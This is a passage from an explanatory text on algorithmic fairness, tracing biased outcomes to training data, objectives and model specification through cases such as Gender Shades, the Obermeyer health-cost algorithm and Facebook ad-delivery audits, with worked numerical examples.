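The best-known case of apparent under-representation is software that guesses gender from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. It first examined two standard collections of test photographs and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience.

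They therefore built their own test from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because women held a large share of the seats and because skin colour differed widely between the African and Nordic countries. A dermatologist assigned the definitive skin-type labels on a six-point scale, which Buolamwini and Gebru split into two groups, the three lightest types and the three darkest. The products made the following errors.

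| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose, which could have explained part of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru tested this on the South African portraits alone, which were consistent in quality and included people of both skin-type groups. Among these, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one else.

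This is strong evidence of a disparity but only indirect evidence of its cause. None of the companies had said what photographs they used for training, and the skewed collections that Buolamwini and Gebru examined were for testing. But a skewed test set can hide a disparity. If IBM's product kept the same error rate for each group on a test with IJB-A's mix of people, its overall error would be about 5% instead of 12%. Buolamwini and Gebru also doubted that skin colour fully explained the disparity. They suggested that skin colour may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training photographs.

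Microsoft, Face++ and IBM all released new versions within seven months. In August 2018, their error rates for darker-skinned women on the same portraits were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower than in the first audit. The gap in error rates between the best and worst groups fell from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively, and made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

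Outsiders do not know how much of the improvement in IBM's and Microsoft's products came from data. Both companies stressed the importance of more varied data when they announced their updates, but they may have made other changes too. They could also have rebuilt the test from its published description and fitted their products to it. The error rates also depended on how they were measured. IBM reported a rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, against 17.0% in the independent test, because it counted only predictions made with more than 99% confidence.

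Later audits still found gaps. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) tested gender classification on photographs of cricketers. Microsoft's product identified the correct gender in 98.22% of the unaltered images, but disparities for players from the Global North ranged from nearly 3% for Microsoft to nearly 10% for Face++.

*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three other classifiers on faces from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. On images from one version of the generator, InsightFace correctly identified the gender of 84.8% of women generated as "happy" and 28.5% of those generated as "unhappy". For DeepFace, another of the classifiers, the figures were 68.7% and 11.3%. The only gender these imaginary people have is the one in the prompt, so the generator may have caused some of these errors. Still, the results suggest that a test on smiling official portraits can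 miss a large part of the problem.

### Face recognition since *Gender Shades*

Face recognition software decides whether two photographs show the same person. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of one person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that false-positive rates often varied between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false-negative rates often varied by factors below 3.

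In September 2026, Singal reported that demographic disparities persisted in NIST's latest face recognition results, even as the ranking of the best products changed (*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*).

Britain's National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's facial recognition software, which police use to search the Police National Database. At a low accuracy setting, the false-positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. The rate for Black subjects was nearly 140 times that for white subjects.

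According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the Home Office said it had since bought a replacement with "no statistically significant" bias. Cognitec told Biometric Update that upgrades after version 5.5 had significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). If both are right, the faces themselves did not make the disparity unavoidable, but the improvement could have come from the training photographs or from something else in the pipeline.

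Part of the harm came from decisions after training. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces knew the system was biased and successfully lobbied to use it because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. False matches can lead to wrongful arrests, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases in the United States by March 2026.

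### Measurement that differs between groups

Suppose two factories each make 10 mistakes per 1,000 products. Inspectors catch 80% of the mistakes at the first factory and 20% at the second, so they record 8 and 2 mistakes respectively. A model trained on those records will correctly learn that the first factory has four times as many recorded mistakes. More data of the same kind will make the estimate more precise but no closer to the truth. Suresh and Guttag give a version of this example without the numbers. They also note that in medicine, doctors misdiagnose some groups more often than others, so a recorded diagnosis is a less accurate sign of illness in those groups.

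Human judgements can be uneven in the same way, as in the hiring case. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (2024) describes an experiment by Brock and De Haas in which more than 300 Turkish loan officers were biased against female applicants even when men and women had identical profiles. A model trained to imitate such decisions would learn to rate women as worse applicants.

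Measurement errors are harder to detect than a shortage of examples. If a heart-attack model was trained on too few women, testing it on enough accurately diagnosed women will reveal the problem. But if raters undervalue women, the test data will normally contain the same error as the training data. A model that reproduces the ratings perfectly will look perfectly accurate for both sexes and will satisfy equalised odds with respect to those ratings.

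In criminal-justice data, the same bias can come from measurement or from the choice of target, depending on what the software is meant to predict. Risk-assessment software often uses arrests as a proxy for crime, but police patrol minority communities more heavily and so make more arrests there for the same amount of crime. The fault is in the data if the target is crime, because arrests record it inaccurately, but if the target is arrest, the records may be accurate and the fault is in the objective. Using medical cost as a proxy for medical need is a clearer case of a faulty objective.

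The inputs can also be worse for some groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that false negatives in face recognition increase with poor lighting or under-exposure of dark-skinned people, and when a camera is not adjusted for very tall or short people. False positives differ between groups even in good photographs, and NIST names under-representation in the training images as one possible cause. The distinction matters because retraining on more faces is an indirect remedy for bad lighting. In 2019 researchers from the Florida Institute of Technology and the University of Notre Dame concluded that image quality might matter more than the balance of numbers between groups, according to Biometric Update's *Report indicates facial biometric accuracy improving but image quality could help further*.

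### Outcomes known only for selected people

A bank learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases that person. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) proved that, under certain conditions, the more a judge disfavours a group, the more a model trained on that judge's cases favours it, although one might expect the model to inherit the judge's prejudice.

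Suppose 100 white and 100 Black defendants have identical written records. The judge also sees how they behave in court, which nobody writes down. In each group, 40 defendants have a 10% risk of failing to return, 40 have a 30% risk and 20 have a 60% risk, for an average of 28%.

The judge estimates these risks correctly but applies a stricter standard to Black defendants, releasing them only if their risk is at most 20%, compared with 40% for white defendants. The judge therefore releases 80 white defendants, of whom 16 fail to return (4 from the low-risk group and 12 from the middle one), and 40 Black defendants, of whom 4 fail to return.

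A model trained on the written records and race of the released defendants will predict a 20% risk for white defendants and 10% for Black defendants. If the court then released everyone with a predicted risk below 15%, it would release all 100 Black defendants and none of the white ones. If the judge had been impartial and used the 40% limit for everyone, the model would have predicted 20% for both groups. The judge's prejudice makes the model underestimate Black defendants' risk by 18 points instead of 8, which is less accurate but works in their favour.

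The reversal depends on what the model predicts. Rambachan and Roth also considered a model that predicts the human decision, and one that predicts the outcome, with zero filled in wherever nobody observed it. For the same 200 defendants, with appearance in court as the outcome, the three choices give these results.

| What the model predicts | White defendants | Black defendants | Group the model favours |
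|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, learned from released defendants only | 80% | 90% | Black |
| Release by the judge | 80% | 40% | White |
| Appearance, with every detained defendant counted as absent | 64% | 36% | White |

All three models learn from the same judge's decisions, and 72% of each group would appear in court if the judge released everyone. In this example, the choice of target and of who counts as a training example determines which group benefits, so the slogan "bias in, bias out" is incomplete even when the bias begins with the data.

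The theorem needs several assumptions. The judge must have useful information that the records lack, since otherwise the released defendants would be no safer than one would predict from their records. The prejudice must work like a different threshold for one group, whether it comes from preferences, costs or misperceptions. Rambachan and Roth allow for some random noise in the judge's estimates, within limits, but note that stereotypes may lead to other results. The recorded outcome must also be accurate, so the theorem doesn't cover cases where police officers fabricate evidence against one group.

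The model must have race as an input or be able to reconstruct it easily from other inputs. In the bail example, a model without this information would pool the 120 released defendants, 20 of whom failed to return, and predict a 16.7% risk for everyone. Finally, the theorem describes the best possible predictor with unlimited data. A judge who releases very few Black defendants leaves a small sample, so a real model's predictions for them could be too noisy to help them reliably.

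Rambachan and Roth tested the idea on New York's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. They treated the officers' stated reasons for each stop as information a data scientist would lack. Starting from real searches, they deleted some of the results to imitate officers with different degrees of prejudice, always keeping half of the cases as searches. As the simulated prejudice against African Americans grew, a model trained on the remaining search results placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half. Models that predicted the search itself, or counted unsearched people as carrying nothing, placed more African Americans there.

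The experiment confirms that the mechanism works with real features and a finite sample. It can't show how often real prejudice takes the required form, because Rambachan and Roth built that form into the simulation.

### Feedback from a model's own decisions

When a model's decisions determine which data people collect next, an early imbalance can maintain itself. Suresh and Guttag mention a factory that looks worse because it is monitored more strictly, which leads to even more monitoring. Predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols, is the standard example.

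Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed feedback loops between police patrols and crime records in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), using a model that resembles drawing balls from an urn. Suppose two districts have equal crime rates, but by chance the records contain six crimes from the first and four from the second. Each day the police patrol one district, with a probability equal to its share of recorded crimes, and add any crime they find to the records. The first district has a 60% chance of a patrol, so it also has a 60% chance of contributing the next recorded crime. Its expected share of recorded crimes stays at 60% indefinitely, although its share of actual crime is 50%.

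Individual runs of this process drift before they settle, and the first district ends up with more than half the patrols in about three out of four runs. If one district has slightly more crime than the other, its share of patrols approaches 100% in the long run. More days of data do not correct the error, because the police observe crime only where they patrol.

Ensign and colleagues showed that crimes reported by residents weaken the feedback but don't remove it. They also found a correction that changes only which crimes enter the prediction software's records. If one district has a 60% chance of a patrol and the other has a 40% chance, the police record each crime they discover with a probability of 40% in the first district and 60% in the second. The chance of a new record is then 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4) times the crime rate in either district, so equal crime rates produce equal additions on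 average.

Feedback can therefore produce bias even if the training algorithm summarises the available records perfectly in every round, because the model's use affects the data it is trained on next.

### What balancing the data leaves in place

Balancing the data should remove a disparity if imbalance is its only cause. Researchers have tried this, but "balanced" can mean different things. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, reviewed 415 papers and found widespread confusion between two problems. In one, a model performs worse for some group, often because the training data contain too few examples of that group. In the other, the model's predictions depend on group membership, often because the target is correlated with membership in the training data. Equalizing group sizes addresses only the shortage of examples. For example,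 a dataset of 500 men and 500 women is balanced in numbers, but if 400 of the men and 200 of the women repaid their loans, gender still predicts repayment.

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2019), Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to label objects and activities in photographs, then measured how well another model could guess a person's gender from the labels alone. That model guessed more accurately from the networks' predicted labels than from the true labels, which is a form of bias amplification. When they selected photographs so that each label occurred equally often with men and women, the networks still amplified the association between labels and gender about as much as before.

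One explanation for bias that remains after balancing a training set by gender is that photographs contain things nobody has labelled. Suppose equal numbers of men and women cook in the training set, but the women appear with children more often. A network may learn to treat children as a sign of cooking and then predict cooking too often for women. The remaining bias would still come from the data, through a correlation that balancing did not remove.

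Experiments on face recognition suggest that training on equal numbers of faces from each group does not necessarily minimize bias. In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020), Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer compared seven mixes of men and women across three loss functions and two datasets, for a total of 42 training runs. The balanced mix produced neither equal accuracy for men and women nor the smallest gap between them. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues found less racial bias after training only on African faces than after training on a racially balanced set.

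Equal numbers of examples don't guarantee equal information about each group. The typical error in an estimated average is σ/√n, where σ is the spread of the values and n is the number of examples, so a group with twice the spread needs four times as many examples for the same precision. Some groups may also have poorer photographs, or faces that a particular network distinguishes less accurately.

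Recent results from balanced data are mixed. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, FairFace, a classifier trained on the racially balanced dataset of the same name, was more consistent across women's expressions and other attributes than InsightFace and DeepFace. This result is encouraging, but the three classifiers differ in more than their data. In the image-sharpening experiments, the same balanced photographs gave much more even results with DDRM than with PULSE. Changing a network's architecture can also change the gap between groups in face recognition.

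Balancing the data rules out only the imbalance that the experimenters removed, so any disparity that remains could come from unlabelled correlations, uneven measurement, the objective, the model specification or the training algorithm.

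## How the objective produces biased outcomes

A model can disadvantage a group even when its training data are accurate and include plenty of examples from every group. Developers choose what the model predicts and how to score its mistakes, and either choice can favour one group over another.

### Medical cost as a proxy for medical need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so they use software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used, using scores, health records and insurance claims for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. Patients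 in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th percentile for a place.

The tool did not use race as an input, but Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at any given score.

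The bias came from the tool's target. The developer had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs, which it did about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including barriers to care that come with poverty, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and Black patients' lower trust in the health system.

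Suppose each chronic condition adds $2,000 a year to a white patient's costs and $1,600 to a Black patient's. A programme that admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000 would then take white patients with four conditions, but Black patients only if they have five. More accurate cost predictions would apply these unequal cut-offs more consistently. The calibration theorem by Liu and colleagues doesn't address this disparity, since it covers only the quantity the model predicts, which here is cost.

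To estimate the size of the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients in the automatic-enrolment group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No retrained model produced this increase; the simulation used the patients' actual conditions, which a real model would have to predict.

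They also trained three new models on the same patients, again without race as an input, and changed only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Target | Share of all medical costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
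| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients among those identified nearly doubled from the first model to the last, even though all three targets sound reasonable and all three models identified patients who were both expensive and ill.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Obermeyer's team and the manufacturer kept the sample, the inputs and the training process, but replaced the cost target with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Because only the target changed, this indicates that the target was the main cause of the disparity. The remaining 16% could come from the cost component of the new index or from something else.

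Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. If it had chosen the same number of patients by predicted chronic conditions, 29.2% would have been Black.

### Whether the fault was in the data or the objective

Obermeyer and colleagues describe their remedy as changing "the data we feed the algorithm", meaning the labels. Under the definitions used here, the fault was in the objective, because the insurance claims recorded the costs correctly. But predicting cost produced this disparity only because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick patients of other races. The developer could change the prediction target but not the unequal spending.

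Rambachan and colleagues offer two interpretations of the case. Cost may have been a convenient proxy for health, which has no obvious single measure. Or cost may have been what hospitals and insurers wanted to predict, in which case their interests conflicted with society's. A better proxy would satisfy everyone under the first interpretation, but under the second, somebody would have to persuade or force the hospitals to pursue a different goal. The manufacturer's willingness to cooperate supports the first interpretation. However, Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the programme existed partly to reduce costs, so the second may be partly right too.

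Either way, they could identify the cause because they knew the target. Kleinberg and colleagues consider this a major advantage of algorithms over human decision-makers. An outsider can read what a model was trained to maximise and ask whether that target was sensible, whereas a manager may not know the real reason they hired a particular salesperson. Similar questions arise when developers tune language models towards answers that people prefer.

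### Weighting the groups

The loss function can create a disparity even if nobody disputes the target. In the one-parameter model, group A supplied 90% of the examples and therefore 90% of the weight in the average loss. If the two groups count equally instead, the loss is

L(c) = 0.5c² + 0.5(c − 10)²

and its slope is

L′(c) = c + (c − 10) = 2c − 10.

The slope is zero at c = 5, where the squared error is 25 for both groups. The average over all examples rises from 9 to 25, so this model is worse by the original objective but better for group B.

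Balancing the data also gives c = 5, because each group then contributes half of the average loss. Group B's original error of 81 can therefore correctly be blamed on either the unbalanced data or the objective, which counted every example equally. The border between data and objective is not sharp in such cases.

The two remedies can still behave differently during training. Suppose the training algorithm updates c after every single example, with a step size of 0.1. With balanced data, an example from group B moves c from 5 to 6. With the original data and equal group weights, examples from B are rarer but each counts five times as much, so one of them moves c from 5 all the way to 10. The lowest point of the loss is the same, but training jumps around it more. (A cap on each example's contribution to an update can also change the groups' influence, without any change to the written formula.)

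### Training for the worst-off group

Fixed weights require someone to decide how much each group should count. An alternative is to minimise the loss of whichever group currently has the highest. This is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, and its objective is

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g is the average loss in group g. For groups A and B, the larger of c² and (c − 10)² is smallest at c = 5, so the result is the same as with equal weights.

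The results differ if one group is harder to predict. Suppose half of group B has the true value 0 and the other half has 20. The group's average is still 10, but its squared error is now (c − 10)² + 100. Equal weights still give c = 5, with errors of 25 for A and 125 for B. Worst-group training gives c = 10, with an error of 100 for both. This quadruples group A's error to reduce group B's by a fifth. Many people would not consider that an improvement.

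*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested the method on large networks. In one task, a network classified celebrities' hair in photographs as blond or dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men, so a network could do well on average by associating blond hair with women. The table gives accuracy on new photographs, both overall and for the worst group among the four combinations of gender and hair colour.

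| Training settings | Ordinary objective: average | Ordinary objective: worst group | Worst-group objective: average | Worst-group objective: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

With default settings, the change of objective made no difference to the worst group. Both networks classified almost every training photograph correctly, so the training loss was close to zero in all four groups and the worst-group objective had almost nothing left to reduce. The errors appeared only on new photographs. (On a bird-recognition task, the worst-group objective did help under default settings, raising the lowest group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%.)

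The objective mattered far more once Sagawa and colleagues prevented the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a strong penalty, which is part of the model specification, or with early stopping, which is part of the training algorithm. In the hair-colour task, changing only the objective did not improve the worst group's accuracy, and changing only the stopping time lowered it by 16 points. Changing both raised it by 47 points. Because the gain did not come from any single part of the pipeline, it is difficult to attribute the original failure to one part alone.

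In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2022), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues matched the leading methods of the time with simpler ones, equalising the sizes of classes or groups by discarding or reweighting examples. They also found that group labels mattered more for choosing among trained models than for training them.

### Objectives that serve a business

A system can treat similar people alike and still harm one group more if its purpose is harmful. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, made this point in *How “Unbiased” AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*, a letter he wrote after LeCun and Gebru's argument over PULSE. He imagines software, built from unbiased data, that helps payday lenders optimise their interest rates. In California, a lender can charge 459% annual interest on a 14-day loan of $100, or about $17.60. Black Americans use such loans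 disproportionately, so the software would disproportionately hurt them.

Online advertising provides experimental evidence. Whenever there is space to show a Facebook user an ad, the company's software holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

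total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. An ad can therefore fail to reach a group because other advertisers outbid its advertiser, or because the software predicts that the group will not be interested.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found evidence that price affects who sees an ad. Working with a small careers website, they ran an ad in 191 countries for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They aimed it at all adults and initially offered at most $0.20 per click. Facebook showed it 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women. The relative gap was largest at ages 35 to 44, where Facebook showed the ad 45% more times to men than to women.

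Facebook advised advertisers to bid about 5 cents more per click to reach women than men, with the largest differences between the ages of 25 and 44. If it takes 25 cents to win an auction for a young woman and 15 cents for a young man, an advertiser who offers 20 cents will reach only the man. Women's behaviour did not explain the gap in how many men and women the ad reached. Women were at least as active on Facebook as men, and they clicked on the ad more often when they saw it (0.167% of showings, against 0.131%). The gap was also not related to women's education, employment or legal equality in each country.

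Data from an online retailer may explain why it costs more to show ads to women. Women who clicked on the retailer's ads were more likely than men to put a product in their shopping cart. Competition from shops may therefore have unintentionally reduced the number of women who saw a careers ad. Lambrecht and Tucker call this explanation suggestive because they could not observe the auctions. They also ran only one ad. Similar campaigns on Google, Instagram and Twitter also reached more men, although men clicked more often on Instagram too.

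In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues separated the effect of price from the effect of content. They first ran the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% male at very low budgets and under 45% male at high ones, which supports the price explanation. They then kept the budget and intended audience fixed and changed the content. A bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was over 75% male, and a cosmetics ad reached one that was over 90% female.

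The image caused most of the difference between the ads' audiences. When Ali and colleagues swapped the two ads' images partway through a run, the audiences reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often men and women clicked. This suggested that Facebook's software was predicting people's interest from the image itself. To check, the researchers made photographs 98% transparent, so that users saw only a white square. In a test aimed at all US adults, the audience was still 58% male for ads with invisible "masculine" photographs, compared with 44% for those with invisible "feminine" ones.

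They found the same pattern in ads for jobs and housing. They ran ads for eleven occupations at the same time, with the same budget, and targeted the same people, so that all the ads faced the same competition. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs. For housing ads, the share of Black users ranged from 51% to over 72%. Facebook does not report race, so they used voter records to build an audience of white people from some regions and Black people from others, and inferred race from location.

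The software's predictions may have been accurate. If men click more often on ads for lumber jobs, the system was serving its objective well, and better data would not have made the audience more balanced. Outsiders cannot check this without access to the predictions. Even if the predictions were accurate, women who were not shown the ads had less chance to learn about the jobs.

### Later audits of ad delivery

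*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) extends these methods to ads for schools. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Facebook's parent company, Meta, introduced the Variance Reduction System for housing ads. The system compares each group's share of an ad's showings with its share of all the ads shown to the eligible audience, and adjusts bids to bring the two shares closer. If women receive 60% of an ad's showings but 50% of the showings of all ads to that audience, the "variance" is 10%.

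Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of otherwise identical ads, with and without the system. In the 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was always above 10% without the system and always below 10% with it, including 15 cases below 5%. But with the system, the ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons for a hair-product ad, the disparity narrowed but both groups saw less of the ad, so the group that had been missing out did not benefit.

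Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it had much less effect. The audience for the hair-product ad was 60–65% Black without the system, 43–44% when Imana and colleagues labelled the ad as a housing ad, and 55–60% when they labelled it as a job or credit ad.

The settlement also relies on a proxy, because it counts how many times an ad is shown instead of how many people see it. Showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal.

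Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an advertiser's budget between groups. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system, at a lower cost, so fairness did not require the extra expense. *Into the Unknown* (2026) also discusses budget splitting as an alternative, and notes that Meta's system works only on Meta's own platforms. Lambrecht and Tucker had tried a similar approach years earlier, with separate campaigns for men and women, but Facebook rejected their ad under its rules against discrimination in employment advertising.

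The dispute over job ads continues in Europe. In an October 2026 Anadolu Ajansı interview, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, a lawyer for the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann said that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had found gender discrimination in how Meta shows job ads.

### From probabilities to decisions

An auction can turn a small difference in predictions into a large difference in outcomes, because only one ad wins. Suppose an ad's total value is 1.1 for men and 1.0 for women, and its strongest competitor has a value of 1.05 for everyone. The ad then wins every auction for a man and none for a woman.

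A classifier can have the same effect when it must choose a single label. Suppose 67% of the people cooking in a set of training photographs are women, and the model cannot tell from some new photographs whether the cook is a man or a woman. The best estimate for each of these is a 67% chance of a woman. If the model labels a share q of them "woman", its expected error rate is

0.33q + 0.67(1 − q) = 0.67 − 0.34q.

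If a model gives every photograph a 67% probability of showing a woman, labelling them all "woman" produces the lowest error rate, 33%. Labelling a random 67% of them "woman" would preserve the original proportion, but about 44% of the labels would be wrong. Always choosing the likelier label therefore turns a 67% association into 100%, even though the model's probabilities are accurate. This rule operates after training, but it has its own objective, which is to minimize errors.

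*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reports a well-known case of bias amplification. Women made up 67% of the people cooking in the training photographs, but the model labelled 84% of the cooks in new photographs as women. The decision rule alone could produce this result. Suppose the cook's gender is obvious in 48% of photographs and impossible to determine in the other 52%. If the model labels every unclear cook "woman" because that label is more likely, the share of cooks labelled "woman" is 0.48 × 67% + 0.52 × 100%, or about 84%.

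That calculation shows only that the explanation is possible. The model's probabilities could also have been skewed, and averaging them would help to distinguish the two. An average near 67% would suggest that the decision rule was at fault, while one near 84% would suggest a fault earlier in the pipeline. Without retraining the model, Zhao and colleagues reduced amplification by 40.5% in the task that included cooking. They did this by choosing the labels for all the photographs jointly, so that the overall proportions stayed close to those in the training data.

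Decision rules don't explain every later result. The networks in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* still amplified gender associations after the data was balanced. Balancing left no overall association for a decision rule to exaggerate, although the rule could still exaggerate the unlabelled correlations that remained.

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues studied amplification under more controlled conditions in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), using an image-classification task with artificial groups. Amplification occurred mainly when an image's group was easier to recognise than its class. This fits the cooking example, since a model can rely on an association with something easy to recognise when the answer itself is harder to recognise. But amplification also varied with the model's capacity and the amount of training data, and it changed considerably during training.

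## How the model specification produces biased outcomes

The one-parameter model gave group A a squared error of 1 and group B a squared error of 81. Suppose an engineer adds a second parameter, b, which changes the prediction for members of group B only, and leaves the data and the loss function alone. The prediction for group A is still c, and the prediction for group B is c + b, so the average loss is

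L(c, b) = 0.9c² + 0.1(c + b − 10)²

The loss is lowest at c = 0 and b = 10, where the model predicts 0 for group A and 10 for group B, with zero error for both. Gradient descent with a small enough step reaches these values from any starting point, so the training algorithm does not need to change.

Balancing the data or reweighting the groups also removed the disparity, but only by raising group A's error to 25. The extra parameter removed it without raising either group's error. That is a good reason to attribute group B's error of 81 to the specification, provided that the engineer could have used group membership. If nobody had recorded group membership, the same error would be a fault in the data.

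### Inputs that identify only part of a group

Developers often leave group membership out of a model, but another input can still partly reveal it. Suppose the training data include a yes-or-no feature that is "yes" for 80% of group B and for nobody in group A. The best prediction for people with a "yes" is 10. Out of every 92 people with a "no", 90 belong to group A and 2 to group B, so the best prediction for them is their average outcome, about 0.22.

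Group B's average error falls from 81 to about 19, but the error rises to about 96 for the fifth of the group without the feature. A comparison of group averages would show only the improvement.

### One formula for groups that differ

Adding group membership does not always help. Suppose the model has an input x, with an average of 0 and an average square of 1 in both groups. The true value is x for members of group A and 3x for members of group B. The model predicts wx for everybody, so its average loss is

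L(w) = 0.9(w − 1)² + 0.1(w − 3)²

The lowest point is at w = 1.2, where the errors are 0.04 for group A and 3.24 for group B. Adding the parameter b changes nothing, because the true values average 0 in both groups, so the best b is 0. The groups differ in how the input relates to the target, a situation Suresh and Guttag call aggregation bias. To remove the error, the model needs a separate slope for group B.

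Giving each group its own slopes and constant amounts to fitting separate models. Each model can fit its own group, but group B's model then learns from only a tenth of the data, so its estimates are noisier. Whether separate models are better depends on how much the groups differ and how many examples the smaller group has.

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared separate classifiers for each group with one carefully tuned classifier for all groups. The table gives the gap between groups in percentage points, using AUC for the two skin tasks and accuracy for the others. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a malignant case above a harmless one.

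| What the model predicts | Groups | Gap with one classifier | Gap with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavy hair | Gender | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Gender | White or other | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Ethnicity | Gender | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Whether the face is visible | Gender | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Malignancy (HAM10000 images) | Age | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Malignancy (Fitz17k images) | Skin type | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Type of bird | Background | 2.9 | 20.4 |

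Separate classifiers narrowed the gap in only two of the seven tasks. In one of those, predicting gender, accuracy for the worse-served group also fell, from 91.8% to 90.8%. In the bird task, overall accuracy fell from 85.6% to 74.6%. Birds and backgrounds are strongly associated in that dataset, so a classifier trained on one background probably had too few examples of the birds that seldom appear there. These results suggest that in image classification the groups often have enough in common for shared training to work better than separate formulas, though they don't refute the arithmetic.

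### England's A-level grades in 2020

A levels are exams that pupils usually take at 18 and that universities use to select students. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (Ofqual, 2020) explains how Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, calculated grades after the government cancelled that summer's exams.

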